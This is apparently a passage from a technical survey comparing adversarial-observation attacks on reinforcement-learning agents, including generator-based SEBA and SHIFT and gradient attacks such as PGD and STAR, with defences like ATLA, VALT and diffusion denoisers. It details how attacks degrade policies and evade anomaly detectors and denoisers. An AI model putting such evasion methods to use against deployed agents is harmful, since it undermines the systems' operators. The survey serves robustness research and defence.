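Most of this lead disappeared when Huang and colleagues removed the discriminator. A gradient attack could use the same discriminator by adding its realism term to the loss at every step. They didn't test this, so their comparison doesn't show that a generator makes an attack harder to see.

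Comparing attacks that do equal damage could also reverse the ranking. In Yu and Sun's experiment, white-box FGSM lowered the victim's Pong score to −21 with changes smaller than one brightness level. SEBA's victim still won, even though SEBA could change pixels by up to eight levels (8/255). The victims were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. An attacker who can reach the same score with a smaller budget has little reason to use the full 8/255.

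### Why a generator can lose

Suppose a generator and a per-step attack minimise the same loss $\ell(s,\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation added to frame $s$. The per-step attack can choose the best $\delta$ for each frame separately. The generator has to use one set of weights $\phi$ for all frames, so on average it can't do better:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[\ell\big(s, G_\phi(s)\big)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[\min_\delta\ \ell(s,\delta)\right]$$

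Suppose one frame has the loss $(\delta-1)^2$ and another has $(\delta+1)^2$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. A per-step attack chooses 1 for the first and −1 for the second, which brings both losses to zero. A generator that produces the same perturbation for both frames does best with 0, which leaves a loss of 1 on each. A larger network could learn to tell the frames apart, but Baluja and Fischer's generator drifted towards a single pattern. A generator also has to handle frames it never saw in training, while a per-step attack works directly on whatever frame appears.

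### Why a generator can win

The inequality assumes that the per-step attack finds the best perturbation, which a few gradient steps may not do. A generator learns from thousands of frames, so it may find a pattern that a short search on one frame would miss. This could help most where the gradient's direction is unstable.

The per-step attack may also minimise the wrong loss. In the earlier example with the ledge, a perfect MAD attack leaves the victim with a return of 6, while a generator trained on the return can bring it down to −8. Minimising the return is a harder problem, but a generator that solves it imperfectly can still do more harm than a perfect per-step attack.

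SEBA's critic takes later alterations into account, so a better objective could explain its success on the simulated bodies. Weak baselines could also explain it. Running PGD on SEBA's generator loss, with the same critic and discriminator but optimising each frame separately, could separate these explanations. If this did much more harm than the generator, SEBA's advantage over ordinary PGD would come from its loss, and using one network for every frame would weaken the attack.

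### Recent gradient attacks

Gradient attacks have improved as well. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that attacks aimed at a single sampled action have little effect on the policy as a whole, especially when actions are continuous. Their attack, DAPGD, pushes the whole distribution of actions away from the clean one. For discrete actions it increases the Bhattacharyya distance,

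$$-\log \sum_a \sqrt{\pi(a \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s+\delta)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less. Like MAD, DAPGD rewards any change in behaviour and ignores how much the change costs the victim.

Like the KL divergence, this distance has a gradient of zero when $\delta$ is zero. Wang and colleagues used DAPGD as a baseline for CIVA. Their printed algorithm starts with $\delta = 0$ and follows the sign of the gradient, so as written it would never change $\delta$. Rounding errors or a random start omitted from the printed algorithm may have prevented this in practice, but such a small detail can weaken a baseline.

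Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) combine per-step gradients with a trained network in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first show that an attack's effect depends on which parts of the observation it perturbs. A simulated wheeled robot still reached its goal when they spread the perturbation evenly over its observation. When they concentrated the same perturbation budget on what the robot sensed in front of it, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

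Their attack, STAR, learns where to concentrate. A network produces a mask $M(s)$ that is 1 for important input numbers and 0 for the rest. The perturbation is

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\big[\beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1 - M(s))\big]\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_s J\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.75$, for instance, important numbers change by three quarters of the budget and the others by one quarter. The attack first adds a little noise to avoid starting from a zero gradient, then uses the victim's gradient to choose the direction of each change. Reinforcement learning trains the mask to lower the victim's return, so STAR can account for later effects even though it computes a new gradient at every step.

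The victims were PPO policies for two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, with 34 numbers in each observation. The table shows how much each attack reduced the average reward per step:

| Attack | Aliengo (budget 0.025) | ANYmal (budget 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| FGSM | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| DI²-FGSM, 20 steps | 28.4% | 38.2% |
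| STAR | 33.9% | 45.4% |

STAR's lead over DI²-FGSM, the best of the eight gradient baselines, is about two standard errors on Aliengo and four on ANYmal. None of the eight is designed to minimise the return. DI²-FGSM is also an odd baseline, because it resizes and pads its input before computing gradients, an operation meant for images. The comparison includes neither PA-AD nor a trained generator, so it is some evidence that planning works better than following per-step gradients, but it doesn't show whether STAR would beat an attack like SEBA. It is also unclear how well a learned mask would work on thousands of pixels.

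### When does training pay for itself?

SEBA used 800,000 victim queries to train against each simulated body and none afterwards. PGD needs no training but makes 20 gradient calls at every step. If a query and a gradient call count equally, the totals are the same after

$$n = \frac{800{,}000}{20} = 40{,}000$$

attacked steps. Beyond that, SEBA has used fewer calls. The same calculation gives very different results for the other attacks:

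| Attack | Calls to the victim per step | Steps until the total equals SEBA's |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, C&W or critic-based | 20 | 40,000 |
| MAD | 11 | about 72,700 |
| Square | 202 | about 3,960 |
| SimBA | 400 | 2,000 |

On Atari, SEBA trained with 400,000 victim queries, so its total query count matches that of the critic-based attack after 20,000 steps. A victim that acts on every fourth frame at 60 frames per second makes 15 decisions a second, so 20,000 steps take about 22 minutes of play.

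However, a gradient call gives the attacker far more information than a query. A query sends the victim a frame and returns an action, which for a simulated walker is a list of six numbers, while a gradient call returns a derivative for each of the frame's 21,168 pixel values. A gradient call also takes roughly three times as much computation, because it adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

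An attacker with the victim's parameters can compute gradients on a private copy, using only computing time, but one without them has to query the real victim, whose owner may limit or record the queries. SimBA and SEBA are therefore the fairest pair to compare, since both are measured by how many times they query the victim for an action. In that comparison, SEBA's generator quickly saves more queries than its training used. SEBA also makes its queries before the attack, while SimBA needs 400 answers about a single frame before the game moves on.

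The totals leave out the rest of SEBA's training, such as its steps in the real environment and the computation for its four networks. They also leave out failed training runs and the search for good settings. For the critic-based attack, they leave out any critic training the attacker has to do first.

### Time per frame

FGSM, which computes a single gradient, is fast enough to attack a game running in real time. Tekgul and Marchal measured how long an attacker has between frames after subtracting the victim's computing time. With a DQN victim in Pong, the attacker had 16.3 milliseconds, and FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds. With PPO or A2C victims, FGSM took 2.1 of the 15.7 milliseconds available. On Walker2d, it took 0.31 of the 7.9 milliseconds available.

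At these speeds, an attacker could compute about twelve gradients per frame against the DQN victim and seven against the others. The 20 calls that PGD made in SEBA's tests would take longer than one frame. These times are for a Quadro P5000, an older graphics card, so newer hardware would allow more gradients per frame.

A trained generator can be slower than a gradient attack. In He and colleagues' Pong test, advRL-GAN took nearly three times as long per frame as FGSM. SHIFT is even slower than advRL-GAN. Huang and colleagues report query counts for SEBA but no running times.

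A fixed pattern is the best choice if only speed matters. Tekgul and Marchal's patterns took between 5 and 138 seconds to prepare for the DQN victim in Pong, and adding one to a frame takes almost no time. With a budget of 0.01, these patterns lowered the victim's score to between −19.8 and −21, almost as far as FGSM did. But in Hussenot and colleagues' test, a constant pattern needed five to ten times the per-frame attack's budget to reduce a victim to random play. Neither Yu and Sun nor Huang and colleagues compare their generator with a fixed pattern in their main results, so it is unclear how much generating a different perturbation for each frame helps.

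FGSM normally alters all four frames in the victim's input, but the victim has already stored three of them. Tekgul and Marchal point out that the attacker would need to rewrite the victim's memory, which requires much stronger access than changing its incoming observations. Hussenot and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient for the newest frame only. A generator that alters all four frames has the same problem.

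### Moving to a new victim

An attacker who has a new victim's parameters can run FGSM, PGD or MAD against it immediately. A critic-based attack may first need a new critic. With SEBA, the attacker has to either train again, using another 800,000 queries, or hope that the old generator still works.

There is little evidence on how well these generators transfer to other victim policies. Neither Yu and Sun nor Huang and colleagues report testing a trained generator on a second victim in their main results. In He and colleagues' Breakout experiments, advRL-GAN still did heavy damage when they generated its attack with a substitute policy. However, this result covers only one game, and transfer between policies with different architectures or training methods may be harder.

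SHIFT doesn't need retraining for a new victim, but it does need that victim's gradients during the attack. Sun and colleagues used it against an ordinary DQN victim and five victims with defences in each of their main test environments.

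## Which defences have been tested against generated observations?

There is almost no direct evidence on defences, because the main texts of advRL-GAN and SEBA report results only for undefended victims. He and colleagues later ran a detector on advRL-GAN's frames, but a detector only flags attacks and doesn't help the victim act well. The closest evidence comes from SHIFT, which Sun and colleagues tested against five defences. SHIFT can generate whole new scenes, so its results apply only partly to a GAN that must stay within a pixel budget.

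### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues turned their 2020 result, that an attack can't do much harm if it hardly changes the policy's actions, into a training penalty. A PPO policy for continuous actions draws each action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and its penalty is

$$\frac12 \sum_s \max_{s' \in B(s)} \big(\mu(s') - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s') - \mu(s)\big)$$

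For each state the policy visits, this measures how far the worst allowed observation can move the average action, relative to the policy's own randomness. For DQN, the penalty concerns the action $a^*$ that the policy prefers on the clean frame:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{s' \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(s', a) - Q(s', a^*),\ -c\Big\}$$

The inner difference is positive when some allowed observation gives another action a higher value than $a^*$. The penalty stops falling once the value of $a^*$ exceeds that of every other action by at least $c$ on every allowed observation.

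Finding the worst $s'$ is itself an attack. One method searches for it with noisy gradient steps. Another method, convex relaxation, computes an upper bound on the effect of any allowed observation. With this bound, the defender can sometimes prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the action on a given frame.

In Pong, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, ten steps of PGD lowered an ordinary DQN policy's score from 21 to −21, while a policy trained with the penalty still scored 21. In RoadRunner, the penalised policy's score fell from 34,032 to 20,402. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, an ordinary PPO policy scored 884 under the strongest attack and a penalised one scored 6,074.

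The penalty can also make a policy worse at its task. On HalfCheetah without an attack, the penalised policy scored 3,632, compared with 7,117 for the ordinary one.

This defence assumes that the defender knows which observations the attacker can produce. The penalised DQN scored −20 in Pong when Sun and colleagues blurred the frames, and −18 when they rotated them by one degree. Both changes leave the game easy for a person to follow, but they can alter individual pixels by much more than a small budget allows.

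### Training against a learned adversary

Adding attacked frames to the training data is simpler but works badly. In the 2020 experiments, a DQN policy trained this way scored only 10 in Pong without an attack and still lost by 21 points under PGD.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the attacks in such training were too weak. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains the policy against their learned optimal adversary. It alternates between improving the policy with the adversary frozen and improving the adversary with the policy frozen.

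ATLA addresses a weakness that the penalty doesn't. In Zhang and colleagues' grid world, the attacker trapped the victim even though it had no neural network to make smoother. A policy with eight memory states avoided almost all the harm from the same attacker, so Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with an LSTM, a network that remembers earlier observations.

The table gives the victim's return under the most harmful of six kinds of attack, which included hundreds of separately trained adversaries:

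| Robot | No defence | Penalty | ATLA | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

The combination did best on every robot. ATLA without memory did worse than the penalty on all four, although the paper's text says it did better on Hopper and Walker2d. It was weakest on Ant, which has by far the largest observation, so the method would probably struggle with images. The same kind of adversary did little damage in Atari games, so a policy would learn little from training against it there.

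### Cleaning the observation

Diffusion defences are designed to recover the true frame before the policy acts. DMBP gives a diffusion model the current observation and the recent history, and the policy acts on the model's estimate of the true state. DP-DQN, which shares two authors with SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to produce a set of possible true states and combines it with a policy trained to be pessimistic about which one is correct. Both defences assume that the observation and its history still contain enough information to identify the true state.

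Sun and colleagues tested DP-DQN in Freeway, where an undefended DQN scores 34.1 without an attack:

| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Making PGD's budget 15 times as large lowered the score by only one point. The defence itself may therefore cause much of the gap between 34.1 and 29.0, but the comparison doesn't include DP-DQN's score without an attack.

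In Pong, PGD reduced an undefended PPO policy's score to −21, but the same policy scored 20.8 under PGD when defended with DMBP. SHIFT-O reduced the defended policy's score to −12.3, and SHIFT-I to −20.0. PGD's budget was only 1/255 in this test, so its result doesn't show how well DMBP would work against perturbations as large as SEBA's.

Defences helped more in some games than in others. In Freeway, SHIFT-O left the undefended DQN with 1.2 points and the five defended policies with 10.2 to 22.0. In BankHeist, SHIFT-I reduced every policy's score from 680 to zero, defended or not. The Freeway scores aren't a fair comparison of the defences, because Sun and colleagues gave the victim's Q function less weight when they attacked the three policies defended by training alone.

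Anomaly detection relies on attacked observations looking unusual. In Freeway, two detectors of unusual changes between frames flagged PGD and PA-AD at 15/255 but neither version of SHIFT, and a detector of diffusion-generated images flagged fewer than 5% of SHIFT's frames.

### Why denoising fails against a false scene

A small perturbation leaves the true scene visible. Let $s$ be the true frame and $v$ another frame that could occur in the game, and suppose that they differ by more than $2\epsilon$ at some pixel $i$. If the attacker changes each pixel of $s$ by at most $\epsilon$, then

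$$|s'_i - v_i| \ \ge\ |s_i - v_i| - |s'_i - s_i| \ >\ 2\epsilon - \epsilon \ =\ \epsilon$$

The altered frame is therefore too far from $v$ to have come from it, so a perfect denoiser given the budget could rule $v$ out. With SEBA's budget of 8/255, this works for any two frames that differ by more than 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range, in at least one pixel. Two Pong frames with the ball in different places differ by more than that. A real diffusion model doesn't carry out this test, but the altered frame still contains the information needed for it.

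With SHIFT, the false frame already looks like a normal frame of the game, so there is no noise to remove. Only the history could reveal it, and SHIFT-I makes the history false too. Sun and colleagues varied how often each version attacked a DQN policy with DMBP in Pong:

| Share of steps attacked | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| 50% | −12.6 | −20.6 |
| 25% | −9.8 | −20.2 |
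| 15% | −0.6 | −20.4 |

SHIFT-O passes on the true frame whenever it doesn't attack, and the defended policy did better as the share of true frames grew. Fewer attacks can't fully explain this, because the undefended policy still scored −20.8 with 25% of steps attacked. Under SHIFT-I, DMBP never receives a true frame, however low the share of attacked steps.

### What carries over to GAN attacks

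The penalty's guarantee covers every observation within the budget, whether a gradient or a generator produced the perturbation. But the published Atari results use a budget of 1/255, and a guarantee at that size doesn't cover SEBA's changes, which can be eight times as large.

The denoising results probably carry over to SEBA in part. In Freeway, DP-DQN withstood gradient attacks with almost twice SEBA's budget. However, SEBA learns from the victim's actions, so it could train against the denoiser and policy together. It is unclear whether the PGD and PA-AD attacks also targeted both. SEBA's discriminator also pushes the perturbed frames to look like clean ones, which might make the perturbations harder to remove than ordinary gradient noise.

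SEBA's simulated bodies may also be harder to protect than Atari games. Two images of a walker with very slightly different leg angles may differ by less than 16/255 at every pixel. The argument above doesn't show that such frames can be told apart, so a denoiser could return a slightly wrong pose.

SHIFT's success against these defences doesn't carry over to SEBA, because SHIFT works by moving or removing objects, which SEBA's budget of 8/255 mostly prevents. The result is more relevant to advRL-GAN, because Yu and Sun set no limit on how much a single pixel can change.

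### Training defences from 2025 and 2026

ATLA requires a lot of interaction with the environment because the policy and the adversary each need their own experience. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) remove the adversary's need for separate experience with VALT, a method introduced in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. The adversary's return is the policy's return with the sign reversed, so both can use the same critic and the adversary needs no reinforcement learning of its own.

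VALT also replaces the single worst perturbation with a distribution that favours harmful ones:

$$\nu(s' \mid s) \ \propto\ p(s' \mid s)\, \exp\left(-\frac{V(s,s')}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $p$ is uniform over the allowed observations, and $V(s,s')$ is the value of being in state $s$ when the policy acts on $s'$. A small $\tau$ concentrates the distribution on the most harmful perturbations, while a large $\tau$ makes it close to random noise. VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce perturbations from this distribution. VALT-EPS approximates a similar distribution by mixing random noise with a PGD-style search.

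VALT builds on SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that can reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy. The table gives the lowest average return under any attack in the test:

| Robot | SAC, no defence | SAC with penalty | PPO with penalty | ATLA | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 2,839 | 3,504 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 1,528 | 1,806 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
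| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 281 | 2,359 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | 3,196 | 2,408 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

VALT trained for between 0.5 and 3 million steps, while ATLA needed 10 million, or 20 million on Ant. Part of the difference comes from using SAC, which learns from fewer steps than PPO. But when Nakanishi and colleagues trained a SAC policy on HalfCheetah against a separate PPO adversary, it took 6 million steps, compared with 1 million for VALT.

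The gain in robustness is less consistent. A version of VALT did best on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the penalty alone did better on Walker2d with SAC and on Ant with PPO. On Hopper, even the undefended SAC policy kept almost all of its return.

A training attack can also be too strong. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. If the bridge is the only way to the goal and the attacker hides everything while the policy is on it, the policy can never learn to cross. They therefore allow only attacks that satisfy

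$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

Each $Q$ is the highest return any policy could get under the attack in question, the worst attack or no attack. If the highest return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, $\alpha = 0.6$ requires an attack under which some policy could still get at least 68.

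The best policies are unknown, so in practice the method uses a slowly updated copy of the trained policy instead. A critic that takes the perturbation size as an input predicts the return, and the method searches for the largest size that meets the condition. It then draws the actual size at random, mostly from below that limit. The attack is therefore weaker where a mistake would be hard to recover from.

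Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a SAC policy on HalfCheetah for 30 million steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave policies that resisted a wide range of perturbation sizes, and 0.6 worked best. With or without an attack, that policy had higher returns than policies trained with a fixed or uniformly random perturbation size. The experiments covered only one robot, with three training runs per setting, and did not use images.

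### A generator as the training adversary

Xiao and colleagues suggested that AdvGAN's speed could make adversarial training take less computation. ATLA and VALT-SOFT each do something similar for policies by training a network to produce the perturbations. Neither uses a discriminator, and the largest observation in their tests has 111 numbers. None of the defences described here trains a policy against a GAN generator.

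Unlike an attacker such as SEBA, a defender owns the policy and can train the generator with the policy's gradients instead of hundreds of thousands of queries. A discriminator may not help the defender, though, because it steers the generator away from perturbations that fit a fixed pixel budget but look unnatural, and the policy would then be trained less against them.

The main danger is that the policy learns to beat one particular generator. Suppose the generator always swaps the frames in the two-frame version of Pong. A policy trained against it can learn to move down whenever the ball appears to be going up. That policy would play perfectly under this attack but move the wrong way every time the frames were not swapped.

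A less extreme case would be harder to notice. A frozen generator always applies the same perturbation to a given frame, so the perturbation can reveal the true frame. The policy could learn to use this clue instead of ignoring perturbations. It would then do well against the generator it trained with but badly against a new generator or PGD.

Schott and colleagues saw a related form of overfitting. Policies trained with a single perturbation size resisted perturbations of that size but not ones that were much smaller or larger.

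The results of Nakanishi and colleagues on Ant are harder to interpret. A policy trained against a version of PA-AD trained with PPO kept a return of 4,077 against that kind of attack, but its return fell to −354 when the attack was trained with SAC. The policy may have overfitted to the first attack, or the second may simply be stronger, since a SAC policy trained with only the penalty, and no adversary, showed a similar drop, from 3,351 to 68.

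Alternating training reduces the risk of overfitting to one adversary because the adversary keeps changing, although the policy may forget how to handle earlier versions. Researchers can check for overfitting by training new adversaries against the finished policy, as Zhang and colleagues did for ATLA, and by measuring the policy's return without an attack.
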